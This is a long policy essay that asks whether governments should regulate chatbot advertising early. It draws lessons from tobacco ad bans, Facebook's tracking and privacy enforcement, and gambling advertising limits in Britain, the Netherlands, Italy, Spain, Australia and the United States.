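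Saffer (2003) offers another explanation in *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption*. Each extra dollar of advertising has less effect than the one before, and cigarette companies already spend so much that a little more or less makes no visible difference. Studies that compare local markets, where advertising varies more, usually do find an effect.

Saffer's theory also explains why partial bans often have less effect than hoped. If a government bans cigarette ads on television, companies can buy more in magazines. The replacement ads may work less well, but companies can spend more to make up for it. Only a ban that covers most kinds of marketing leaves them without good alternatives. The Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health, a US government advisory body, heard evidence that after the 1998 settlement ended tobacco billboards, companies put more advertising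 into shops and magazines, particularly magazines with many young readers.

Saffer and Chaloupka (1999) tested the theory in *Tobacco Advertising*, using about 20 years of data from 22 wealthy countries. They controlled for lasting differences between countries and for changes in prices, income and unemployment. They found that a comprehensive set of advertising bans reduced tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while a limited set had little or no effect. A journal published the results in 2000.

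Other studies are less clear. Quentin and colleagues reviewed 24 studies that tracked consumption over time. Eighteen found that bans reduced it, but only 10 found a statistically significant reduction. Five of the 15 studies of the 1971 US ban found a significant fall, and one of those five estimated that by 1992 Americans were smoking 3–4% less than they would have without the ban. Finland's complete ban seemed to cut consumption by 7%, but the country introduced other tobacco rules at the same time.

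Studies comparing countries also conflict. *Youth smoking prevalence in developed and developing countries* lists four earlier studies of adults, of which two found that comprehensive bans had a modest effect and two found none. Blecher (2008), in *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption*, added 30 developing countries to the data and found that bans reduced consumption there.

The newest review that pools such results is by Saad, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence*. They combined 16 studies:

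| Outcome | Pooled result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Currently smoking | Odds ratio 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.95 |
| Starting to smoke | Hazard ratio 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.82 |
| Quitting | Odds ratio 1.10 | 0.86 to 1.40 |

Where bans applied, the odds of being a smoker were 20% lower and the risk of starting was 37% lower. The review found no clear effect on quitting. A 20% reduction in odds lowers the number of smokers by less than 20%. If 25% of people would otherwise smoke, an odds ratio of 0.80 brings the share down to about 21%.

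These effects look surprisingly large because most of the 16 studies examined partial bans, which Saffer and Chaloupka had found to be nearly useless. Saffer and Chaloupka may have underestimated partial bans, perhaps because keeping young people from starting to smoke takes years to affect total sales. But countries that restrict advertising often raise tobacco taxes and limit smoking in public too, so the effects measured in the studies may include those of the other policies.

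The second explanation is hard to dismiss. Most of the studies were observational and had no direct comparison group, and all those with a reported rating had a moderate or high risk of bias, according to the BMJ Group. The results for current smoking also varied enormously, and almost none of that variation was due to chance, so the pooled average could include both bans that had large effects and bans that had none.

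Few governments have tested a complete ban on tobacco marketing. Of the 182 parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, only 17 have banned every kind of marketing the treaty lists, and 37 have banned none.

### Early rules that misfired

Some American states acted before the evidence arrived. North Dakota banned cigarettes in 1895, and many others followed, partly for health reasons and partly because reformers considered smoking immoral. Between 1909 and 1927, fourteen states repealed their bans. Smokers had evaded them easily, and soldiers had made cigarettes respectable during the First World War.

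These states were right that cigarettes were dangerous, though they lacked good evidence. But their campaign may have made later evidence harder to believe. When the surgeon Alton Ochsner suggested in the 1930s and 1940s that smoking was linked to lung cancer, colleagues discounted his work because they knew he opposed smoking. The Surgeon General's history connects this to a wider dislike of moralizing reformers. A government that overstates an uncertain harm could likewise make people less willing to listen when better evidence appears.

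A narrower rule may have backfired in 1955, when the FTC adopted guidelines that ended health claims in cigarette ads. Before then, companies had promised less coughing and throat irritation than other brands. Calfee argued in the magazine Regulation (1986) that such ads constantly reminded people of the worrying effects of smoking, and that early FTC rules had suppressed useful competition over health. His objection has some force, but the ads also encouraged people to switch brands when they might have quit, and their claims were often misleading. Requiring companies to prove their health claims might have preserved the competition without the deception.

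Successful measures can also be withdrawn. Minnesota started the first state-funded media campaign against smoking in the mid-1980s, and the tobacco industry more than tripled its spending on lobbying there. In 1993 the state ended the campaign, citing a budget crisis. According to the National Cancer Institute, cigarette consumption per person fell by 26% during the state's program, faster than in the country as a whole. Over the next few years it rose by 3.1% while the national figure fell. Other causes may have contributed, but the episode shows that a measure's survival can depend more on who opposes it than on whether it works.

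### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Tobacco is a poor guide to how much harm chatbot ads do. Smoking-related illness kills about a third of tobacco users, by Saffer's figure, so anything that sells more cigarettes is harmful. ChatGPT's ads promote hotels, cars and thousands of other products, most of them fairly safe.

In 1970 Congress knew that smoking killed people but not whether commercials made more people smoke, and economists were still arguing about that thirty years later. Congress could ban the commercials anyway because the public would lose little if the commercials turned out to have no effect. Later Supreme Court decisions, such as Lorillard v. Reilly in 2001, have made such bans harder to defend in the United States. Most chatbot ads don't promote a deadly product, so a government has to justify a rule by pointing to the advertising itself, for example with evidence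 that people mistake paid recommendations for honest advice. Researchers have already run randomized experiments on that question, whereas no one had comparable evidence on cigarette commercials in 1970.

Cigarettes are a closer match for ads that promote dangerous products, such as payday loans. The 1971 ban removed cigarette commercials from television but left other advertising in place. Lewit and colleagues valued the anti-smoking messages of 1970 at $75 million, about a third of the value of the cigarette commercials. This implies that broadcasters lost roughly $225 million a year in advertising, yet free television survived. A ban on payday loan ads in chatbots would probably threaten free access even less, although a ban on all ads might threaten it seriously.

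People remember tobacco partly because the worst fears about it came true. Suspected harms that turn out not to exist rarely become famous case studies, so the history of cigarettes can't be used to estimate how often early warnings are correct.

Some harms from chatbot ads should be easier to detect than lung cancer. If a chatbot steers someone to an overpriced flight, the loss occurs the same day. But Doll and Hill could interview hospital patients without help from tobacco companies, whereas chatbot companies hold most of the data on their ads. They could keep the question open by withholding their results, without having to pay skeptical scientists as tobacco companies did. Nobody has shown that OpenAI is doing this. Still, a government that promises to wait for conclusive proof gives companies a reason to withhold evidence.

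Spending could also shift, as it did from television to magazines. If a government banned sponsored placements but not in-answer promotion, advertisers might move some of their money into recommendations inside ChatGPT's answers, which had a strong and mostly unnoticed influence on users in the experiments. The ban could then make users worse off. A rule that covers in-answer promotion from the start avoids this problem, even if it leaves labeled ads alone.

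The 1965 labeling law is the most direct warning for legislators. Chatbot companies that operate in every US state have good reason to want a single national rule, and a requirement to mark ads as "Sponsored" would cost them little. If the same law barred states and regulators from going further, it could leave users with only those labels, which did little to reduce persuasion in the e-book experiment. An expiry date on that bar would help, but the bar in the 1965 law also had one, and Congress renewed it.

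## How social media advertising became hard to change

Tobacco companies already had a huge business when the evidence against cigarettes arrived, so we can learn little from their history about how a practice becomes hard to change. Facebook is a better test of the power problem because its advertising system started from almost nothing in 2007. Within a month, angry users had forced the company to change part of it. By 2025, Facebook's owner, now called Meta, was earning $196 billion a year from ads, and regulators had spent more than a decade trying to change how it used personal data to sell them. But change was still possible, as Apple showed in 2021 when it restricted tracking on iPhones less than a year after announcing its plan.

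### Beacon

Facebook launched its ad system on 6 November 2007. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told advertisers at the launch, "Now marketers are going to be a part of the conversation," according to a company press release (Facebook, 2007).

Beacon, which Facebook (2007) called a core element of the system, caused the trouble. It started with 44 outside websites. These sites told Facebook what its users did there, and Facebook told the users' friends. For example, a man who bought a ring from the online shop Overstock had a few seconds to click an opt-out button. If he missed it, the purchase appeared in his friends' news feeds, as eWeek's *Facebook Lets Users Turn Off Beacon* explained.

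The campaign group MoveOn started a petition against Beacon on 20 November, and more than 50,000 people signed it in nine days. Facebook then began asking users for permission before sharing anything, and in December it let them turn Beacon off completely. Zuckerberg apologized in Facebook's *Announcement* (2007) and admitted the company had taken too long to respond. Facebook closed Beacon in 2009 and later paid $9.5 million into a privacy fund to settle a lawsuit.

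By the end of 2007, a regulator would have known that many people objected to this use of their data. It could have required websites to get a person's consent before sending Facebook any record of what that person did. Such a rule would have cost little and gone further than Zuckerberg's solution, which still let websites send data about people who had turned Beacon off and relied on Facebook's promise not to store it.

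### Tracking and mobile ads

Beacon's users could see that Facebook was tracking them because their purchases were shown to their friends. Later tracking was much less visible. In 2010 Facebook began offering its Like button to other websites, which let it see which users had visited a page even if they never clicked the button. Facebook said at first that it did not use these visits to target ads, but in June 2014 it announced that it would.

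While Facebook was making that promise, a law could have made it binding without costing the company any advertising revenue. Lawmakers would only have had to decide that users should be able to rely on what the company told them, without proof that targeted ads harmed people. After 2014, the same law would have taken away something advertisers were paying for.

Mobile advertising offered a similar opportunity. Facebook had more than 425 million mobile users in December 2011 but was not yet showing them ads, according to Network Computing's *Facebook's IPO Filing*. By the third quarter of 2012, 14% of its ad revenue came from mobile, Facebook (2012) reported. The same report listed new products, including Custom Audiences, which let businesses upload customer lists and show those people ads. In early 2012, a rule requiring consent for tracking on phones would have affected plans rather than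 an existing business. However, regulators then had little evidence about how mobile tracking would affect people.

Facebook's accounts complicate the usual story of a company that slowly became dependent on ads:

| Year | Ad revenue | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $0.76 billion | 98% |
| 2010 | $1.87 billion | 95% |
| 2011 | $3.15 billion | 85% |
| 2025 | $196.2 billion | 98% |

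The early revenue figures come from ClickZ's *Facebook IPO Reveals $3.1B Sales* and the shares from infoDOCKET's *A Selection of Fast Facts and Stats Found in the Facebook IPO* (2012). The 2025 figures come from Meta's annual results (2026).

Ads made up as large a share of Facebook's revenue in 2009 as of Meta's in 2025. Between 2009 and 2011, that share fell while ad revenue quadrupled, so a regulator watching only the share would have thought the company was becoming less dependent on ads. The number of businesses that relied on the ads and the investment in targeting systems also grew. A regulator tracking entrenchment at OpenAI therefore needs to look at these measures and total ad revenue, as well as the share of revenue that comes from ads.

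### Two early laws

US lawmakers passed two important internet laws in the 1990s, before Facebook existed, and both proved hard to change.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post there. If a user posts a lie about someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but usually not Facebook. The law let small forums and large companies host posts without checking each one first. It also blocked many lawsuits that might have revealed harms or pressured companies to prevent them. Congress narrowed the law in 2018 for cases involving sex trafficking but left the main protection in place.

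Section 230 was an early decision to limit liability, so it is more like the ban on further measures in the 1965 cigarette labeling law than like an early rule against a practice. Companies still use it to fight new rules. Bernstein notes in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* that they mostly challenge social media laws under Section 230 and the First Amendment.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, a more conventional early rule, requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the site is aimed at children or its operator knows the child's age. Many social networks responded by banning children under 13, who could get around the ban by entering a false date of birth. The law gives teenagers no special protection.

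Edward Markey, who later wrote to OpenAI about chatbot ads, helped write COPPA as a member of the House. Two decades later, he said he had known 13 was too young but could not get a higher age through Congress. The FTC updated its COPPA rules in 2013 to cover tracking tools such as cookies, and again in 2025, but only Congress could change the age limit, which stayed at 13.

COPPA still gave regulators something to enforce. In 2026, states suing Meta accused it of illegally collecting data from children under 13, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). An early rule can therefore remain useful for decades while a serious flaw in it goes unfixed.

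### Orders and fines

The FTC's main early case against Facebook concerned changes to its privacy settings in 2009. In DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, the former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig recalls that Facebook presented the changes as giving users more control, but that the FTC found they had made private information public. The FTC's final order of 2012 barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings. Outside assessors also had to review its privacy program every two years for 20 years. The order imposed no fine and did not stop Facebook from building profiles for ads.

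In 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Most of those users were included only because a friend had taken the quiz. The FTC decided that Facebook had broken the 2012 order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept closer supervision of its privacy decisions.

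The fine was then the largest the FTC had ever imposed for a privacy violation, but it was only about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not change the advertising business's incentives. In 2023 the FTC proposed barring Meta from making money from minors' data, and Meta challenged the proposal in court.

The European Union went further with its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018 and requires a legal basis for using personal data, such as freely given consent. Meta first argued that personalized ads were part of its contract with users. After European regulators and courts rejected its arguments, Meta began letting users choose in November 2023 between consenting to personalized ads and paying a monthly fee to avoid ads. Critics call this "pay or consent" and doubt that consent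 is freely given if refusing costs money.

In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over this choice under a newer law on large platforms, the Digital Markets Act. Meta had by then added a free option with less personalized ads. In January 2026 it told investors that it had agreed on further changes with the Commission and would begin introducing them that quarter. This was almost eight years after the data protection law took effect. European regulators did eventually change the terms on which Meta sells ads, but only after a substantial delay, even though the law already existed.

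### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple acted much faster. It announced in June 2020 that iPhone apps would need permission to track people across other companies' apps and websites, and it began enforcing the rule in April 2021. Users no longer had to search for a setting to refuse tracking. They could refuse with one tap when a prompt appeared, and many did.

Facebook had tried to rally opposition in December 2020 with full-page newspaper ads arguing that Apple's plan would hurt small businesses that relied on targeted ads. Political support from such businesses makes a practice hard to regulate, but Apple did not need votes in a legislature. It controlled the operating system, and developers had to follow its rules to keep their apps on iPhones.

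In February 2022, Meta's chief financial officer estimated that the change would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue that year, or roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. Meta had reasons to emphasize the damage, and nobody can observe what it would have earned without the change. Still, its revenue fell slightly in 2022, its first annual decline since it went public.

Apple had its own interests, including an advertising business that could benefit from weaker competitors. In 2025 the French competition authority fined it €150 million over how it carried out the policy. Even so, the case counts against the strongest form of the power problem, because people who controlled something the advertiser needed could quickly change an established advertising practice.

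Apple took away one source of data fairly easily, but personalized advertising continued. Meta could still use data on what people did inside Facebook and Instagram, and it rebuilt its targeting to rely more on machine learning. By 2025 its revenue had reached $201 billion, about 70% more than in 2021.

### The 2026 trials

US courts put much more pressure on Meta in 2026. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta the previous day, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

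A Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google responsible for designing their services to be addictive (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Focusing on design helped the plaintiff get around Section 230, because her case did not depend on treating the companies as publishers of users' posts. In June the judge let the $6 million verdict stand (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

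A larger case began on 18 August, when several states took Meta to trial in Oakland. The states accused it of building features that drive compulsive use by children and of misleading families about the risks, according to the California Attorney General. Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What’s in Meta’s Teen Social Media Settlement*). The main agreement includes 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, by JURIST's count, and is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

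The main agreement will generally limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and block their access from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta must also hide like counts from them by default. Meta has six months from late August to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so the deadline falls in February 2027. Nobody yet knows how well the limits will work.

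Meta has ten years to pay the $17 billion settlement, and $1.7 billion a year is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. Rossini (2026) makes the same comparison in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* and suggests that Meta also wants to pressure its competitors. According to News From The States, Meta will pay about 30% of the money only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar restrictions, including a one-hour daily limit. This condition makes some sense, because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram could otherwise move to TikTok.

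The settlement limits how long teenagers use the apps, which reduces the number of ads they can see, but it leaves most of the advertising business in place. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the privacy group EPIC welcomed the settlement but called for more action on the underlying data practices. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continued. Meta settled one of them, brought by a teenager, mid-trial in late October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

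The biggest penalty concerned privacy. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled users about who could get their data, including in the Cambridge Analytica affair (The Straits Times, *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*, 2026). This is believed to be the largest commercial verdict in US history, before adjusting for inflation (Law360, *Takeaways From Meta's $25B Data Privacy Trial Loss*). The penalty is about an eighth of Meta's 2025 revenue and, if higher courts uphold it, is large enough to make other companies more careful about their privacy promises. But it came more than eight years after the public learned about Cambridge Analytica.

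Meta's revenue kept growing through the first of these defeats. In the quarter after the March verdicts, it was 28% higher than a year earlier, according to Meta (2026). The later penalties were far larger, so that quarter is a poor guide to their effect.

### Rules to protect children

Australia chose a simpler rule than the US settlement. Since 10 December 2025, major social media platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million.

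In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The number of children affected must be smaller, because some had several accounts. The removals show that a government can impose a major change on established companies within weeks of a law taking effect, but it is not clear from the figure how many children opened new accounts with false ages, or whether those who left are better off.

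The European Union instead tried to change the ads that children see. Its Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested how this ban works on TikTok with a sock-puppet audit. They analyzed three pairs of accounts, each with one account posing as a user aged 16 or 17 and one posing as a user aged 20 or 21. The accounts in each pair shared an interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. They watched TikTok from Germany for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025.

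The ban seemed to work for ads that TikTok itself sold. The minors' accounts received 28 of these, compared with 515 for the adults' accounts, and the researchers found no consistent sign of profiling in the minors' ads. However, the minors' accounts also received 237 promotional videos from brands and influencers. Of these, 217 matched the account's interest, and only 14 carried TikTok's disclosure label.

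Solarova and colleagues estimated how closely promotions followed a user's interests by comparing each account with others of the same age. Gaming was the subject of 93% of these promotional videos shown to the young gaming fan and none of those shown to the other two minors, a difference of 93 percentage points. The difference was at least 84 points for each minor. Companies may legally target ads at adults, but the difference for the ads TikTok sold and showed to adults was only 10 to 16 points.

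The law does not cover the promotional videos because it defines an ad as content that a platform is paid to promote. When a cosmetics company pays an influencer directly, TikTok gets nothing for that promotion, so the ban on profiling does not apply. Other EU laws prohibit hidden marketing, but they do not specifically require platforms to stop matching it to children's interests.

The audit is small, and the computer model that classified its videos was right about 90% of the time. The audit's high figures show how a rule that defines advertising by who gets paid can miss most of the commercial content people see. They are not direct evidence of a scheme to evade the law, because TikTok also matches ordinary videos to users' interests. A teenager who watches gaming videos would probably see gaming promotions even if no advertiser had tried to reach them, though the result for a child is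 much the same either way.

### How strong the evidence of harm is

The delay in regulating social media looks like a mistake only if the harms were serious enough to justify acting earlier. Some harms are hard to dispute, such as companies sharing private data after promising not to. The claim that social media damages mental health is much more contested.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers recruited American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Deactivating freed about an hour a day and raised reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. People who deactivated also knew less about the news but held less polarized views on political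 issues. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than the people who had kept their accounts.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses Facebook's gradual rollout across US colleges to compare students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that didn't yet. It estimates that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. The effect seems to have come largely from students comparing themselves unfavorably with others.

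The two studies used different methods and found effects of similar size. Small average effects can hide serious harm to a few people, and Facebook has billions of users. The experiment involved adults who were willing to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the college study covered a version of Facebook with no smartphone app and no endless stream of videos. Neither study shows how today's apps affect a 13-year-old. Meta has better data on this. Solarova and colleagues note that internal research leaked by former Meta employee Frances Haugen linked appearance-related content to worse body image among teenage girls.

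These studies also provide little evidence about advertising. Facebook had hardly any ads when it reached the colleges, so targeted advertising cannot explain the harm there. Ads could still have contributed later, by giving the company a reason to keep people scrolling. A government that wanted to regulate the ads themselves would have needed other evidence, such as how tracking people across the web invaded their privacy.

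### Whether AI is repeating the mistake

Many writers now argue that chatbots are following the same path. Bernstein, a law professor, wants governments to regulate chatbots that act as children's companions before business interests become entrenched, even at the risk of losing unforeseen benefits. Barcay (2025) argues in *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster* that big platforms first win users with a helpful product and later make money from them. OpenAI began testing ads a little over three years after ChatGPT became available, while Facebook was almost four years old when it launched its ad system.

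In March 2024, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made the argument in more detail in *AI and the Evolution of Social Media*, published on Schneier on Security. They named five features that made social media harmful and that they expected AI to share: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization.

Schneier and Sanders's predictions about advertising and surveillance have held up fairly well. OpenAI began selling ads less than two years later, and its ad system can use past chats in some countries. OpenAI let businesses upload customer lists within its first year of selling ads, while Facebook introduced that feature in 2012, five years after launching its ad system. But nobody has shown that OpenAI sells promotion inside ChatGPT's answers, which worried Schneier and Sanders most.

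Lock-in works differently for chatbots than for social media. Leaving Facebook is hard because your friends would have to move with you. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude doesn't have to persuade anyone else, though they may lose a chatbot that remembers years of personal details. Kaffee and Pistilli (2025), in *Before AI Exploits Our Chats, Let's Learn from Social Media Mistakes*, add that people can avoid companies funded by ads by running open models on their own computers. Few people are likely to do this, but ad-free competitors give more people an alternative. Monopoly also looks less certain for chatbots, since several large companies offer strong ones.

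Virality matters least for ads under a chatbot's answers. Schneier and Sanders worried that AI would produce false content that spreads through social networks, which is a serious but largely separate problem.

They also call leaving social media unregulated the biggest mistake. But Section 230 and COPPA were both in force before Facebook existed, and Section 230 protected the companies. The history therefore supports the narrower lesson that lawmakers acted early on some issues but did not limit tracking for ads while the business was small.

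Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the day it began testing ads and explained why in a *New York Times* essay two days later, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported. She argues that people have told ChatGPT their most private thoughts, believing it had no hidden motive, and that ad revenue will push OpenAI to weaken its promises about how it uses those thoughts. She does not think ads are wrong in themselves, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles, but she doubted that later versions would.

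Facebook once promised to let users vote on changes to its policies, but Hitzig points out that it later dropped the votes. The example is a little weaker than it sounds, because fewer than one in a thousand users took part in the last vote, in 2012. Facebook's reversal on using Like button data for ads supports her argument better, since users had no say and the change made the company money.

OpenAI's record since February partly supports Hitzig. By August the company had relaxed its ban on health and finance advertisers, and by October it was testing a more prominent ad format. But it has apparently kept its central promise that ads do not influence answers.

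OpenAI also depends far less on ads than Facebook ever did. Ads make up around 6% of its projected revenue for 2026, while Facebook's share never fell below 85% in the years before it went public. This should make OpenAI's practices easier to change now. But ChatGPT ads reached $2 billion in annualized revenue in less than a year, while Facebook's ad revenue was still below that in 2010, three years after its ads launched. If OpenAI's ad business keeps growing this quickly, governments could have less time to act than they had with Facebook.

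Hitzig wants an independent board with binding power over how OpenAI uses conversations for ads. She also suggests charging business customers more to pay for free access, or putting users' data under the control of a cooperative. These would all be large changes. The history of the Like button suggests that governments could start with a smaller one by turning OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of its answers into a legal duty while the company says it is already keeping that promise.

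## How governments restricted gambling advertising after opening the online market

Facebook never needed a government's permission to sell targeted ads. Online betting companies usually need a license, so gambling is a better test of whether a government can allow a practice first and restrict it later. The Netherlands did this within two years, but other countries took much longer:

| Country | Market opened | Main limits on advertising | Time between |
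|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | September 2007 (television ads) | Mostly industry codes | – |
| Italy | In stages from 2006 | Near-total ban, July 2018 | About 12 years |
| Spain | June 2012 (first licenses) | Decree, November 2020 | About 8 years |
| Netherlands | October 2021 | Ban on untargeted ads, July 2023 | 21 months |
| Australia | 2008 (court ruling) | Law passed in August 2026 | About 18 years |
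| United States | May 2018 (court ruling) | Mostly state rules and industry codes | – |

### Britain

Before 2007, only football pools, bingo halls and the National Lottery could advertise gambling on British television, according to IBTimes UK. The Gambling Act 2005 then allowed every licensed gambling company to advertise there. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, counted 152,000 gambling ads on television in 2006, 537,000 in 2008 and 1.39 million in 2012.

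Part of this ninefold increase came from growth in TV advertising overall. Gambling's share of all TV ads rose about sixfold, from 0.7% to 4.1%, according to the marketing research service WARC. Children under 16 saw an average of 211 gambling ads in 2012, or about four a week.

Within six years, the government therefore knew a lot about the growth in advertising, but not about its effects. In 2014 it responded with a series of reviews, described in CMS Law-Now's *Government calls for a review of the UK gambling advertising regulation* (2014). For one of them, it asked the Remote Gambling Association, a trade body, to consider whether its voluntary code should keep gambling ads off television before 9 p.m.

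In 2019 betting companies adopted a voluntary "whistle-to-whistle" ban, which removed their ads from commercial breaks during most live sport before 9 p.m. The ban left most of the marketing in place. *Examining the frequency and nature of gambling marketing in televised broadcasts* found that only 2% of gambling references in football broadcasts came from ads the ban would cover. Far more appeared on players' shirts and around the field.

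A 2023 government white paper left advertising and sponsorship largely untouched, according to Racing Post's *Ripples from proposed Australian ban on gambling ads could be felt*. That year, clubs in the Premier League, England's top football division, agreed to remove gambling sponsors from the front of their shirts after the 2025–26 season, though they could keep them on the sleeves.

### The Netherlands

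The Dutch online gambling market opened in October 2021, and by September 2022 the regulator had licensed 22 companies. They competed fiercely for customers and spent more than €200 million on advertising, according to CMS Law-Now's *Dutch ban on untargeted advertising for online gambling begins 1 July 2023* (2023). That is over €11 per resident, and the advertising provoked a public outcry.

The Dutch government first banned famous people, including former footballers, from appearing in gambling ads. It then planned to end "untargeted" advertising in January 2023, but a public consultation and advice from the Council of State, which reviews draft rules, delayed the ban by six months (SBC News, *Dutch legal minister confirms July ban on ‘untargeted adverts’*, 2023).

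From 1 July 2023, online gambling companies in the Netherlands could no longer advertise on television and radio, in print or in public places. They could still advertise on the internet and on-demand services under certain conditions, including that people could decline the ads (Ó Fathaigh, 2023, *New decree on untargeted gambling advertising*). Sports sponsorship continued until mid-2025. DutchNews (2023) reported that most clubs in the top football division had some financial link to a gambling company, and the later deadline gave them time to replace it.

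In June 2026 the Dutch cabinet proposed banning all online gambling ads and bonuses such as free bets. The junior justice minister, Claudia van Bruggen, said the number of people gambling online and the number with an addiction had both risen sharply since legalization, according to DutchNews' *Cabinet plans ban on online gambling ads and bonuses* (2026). The plan needs parliament's approval. An earlier reform effort stalled in August 2025 when the responsible minister resigned over a dispute about sanctions on Israel, according to Focus Gaming News' *Dutch government proposes gambling ads ban*.

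### Italy and Spain

Italy acted late but went much further. In July 2018, about six weeks after taking office, a new government issued the "Dignity Decree", which banned nearly all gambling advertising. The decree also banned sports sponsorship, but gave companies up to a year to finish existing contracts. Some lotteries were exempt from the ban.

The ban has weakened somewhat in practice. In 2019 the Italian communications regulator decided that companies could still publish information such as betting odds. Some football clubs later signed sponsorship deals with sports news sites that carry a betting company's brand. In 2025 a Senate committee urged the government to lift the sponsorship ban, partly to help football clubs' finances.

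Italians staked about €107 billion on legal gambling in 2018 and nearly €150 billion in 2023, so the market grew despite a near-total advertising ban. The increase is weak evidence of what would have happened without the ban, because these totals count the same money again whenever a player bets their winnings, and the pandemic moved many people from betting shops to websites.

Spain's decree of November 2020 limited most gambling ads on television and radio to between 1 and 5 a.m. It also banned sponsorship on sports shirts, most uses of celebrities, and promotions aimed at new customers. An online gambling trade association challenged the decree in court.

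In April 2024 the Spanish Supreme Court struck down the limits on celebrities and new-customer promotions, along with some restrictions on online ads. The court objected mainly that the government had made these rules by decree without a basis in an act of parliament. The Spanish constitution requires one for such limits on a lawful business, and the court found that the gambling law of 2011 did not provide it. The limits on broadcasting hours and the ban on shirt sponsorship remained in force. Using a decree had saved the government the work of passing a new law, but some of the rules were struck down three and a half years later.

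### Australia

Australia bans online casinos but allows online betting on sports and races. In *The strongest ever gambling reforms* (2026), the economist John Quiggin traces the boom in betting ads to a High Court ruling in favor of the betting company Betfair that struck down most state restrictions. He writes that after two rounds of limits on the ads, in 2013 and 2018, companies moved them from sports broadcasts to general programs.

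The Australian Government's *Wagering Advertising Reform* (2026) reports that after the 2018 limits, gambling ads between 5 a.m. and 8:30 p.m. fell by 96% during one major tennis tournament. But in the 2018 Australian football season, gambling ads after 8:30 p.m. rose by 131% on city television. The total number of gambling ads on television and radio grew by half between 2016–17 and 2018–19.

In June 2023 a parliamentary inquiry led by Peta Murphy, a Labor member, recommended a complete ban on online gambling ads. The ban would have started with social media and inducements such as bonus bets, then extended to live sport and daytime broadcasting, and ended all remaining advertising and sponsorship within three years.

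Under threat of a ban, betting companies voluntarily cut their advertising spending from A$217 million in 2022 to A$82 million in 2024, while the government was still considering its response. Officials worried that companies would raise spending again once they knew what the new rules allowed.

Parliament passed a partial ban in August 2026, by which time a full ban would have been in force under the inquiry's schedule. The Australian Government's *Strongest ever gambling reforms passed* lists the law's main provisions. Betting ads are banned in sports venues, on uniforms, and during live sport between 5 a.m. and 8:30 p.m. Television channels may show no more than three an hour between those times. Online platforms may show them only to adults who are logged in and have the option to opt out. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Australian Government's *Gambling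 reforms 2026*.

Quiggin points out that the hourly cap limits the number of ads but not their length. Three one-minute ads would take as much as a fifth of commercial channels' usual advertising time.

### The United States and household finances

In May 2018 the US Supreme Court overturned a federal law that had kept most states from legalizing sports betting. Within about six years, 38 states had legalized it, most of them online as well as in person. Because they did so at different times, economists can measure the effects by comparing how people's finances changed in states that had just legalized betting with how they changed over the same months in states that had not. The method works if finances in the two groups of states would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

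Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024) used it in *Gambling Away Stability*, with bank and card records from more than 200,000 households. People paid for their bets by saving less, rather than by cutting back on other gambling or entertainment. In the 2024 version of the paper, each dollar bet was associated with about two dollars less in investments. Among households already short of money, credit card debt and overdrafts increased.

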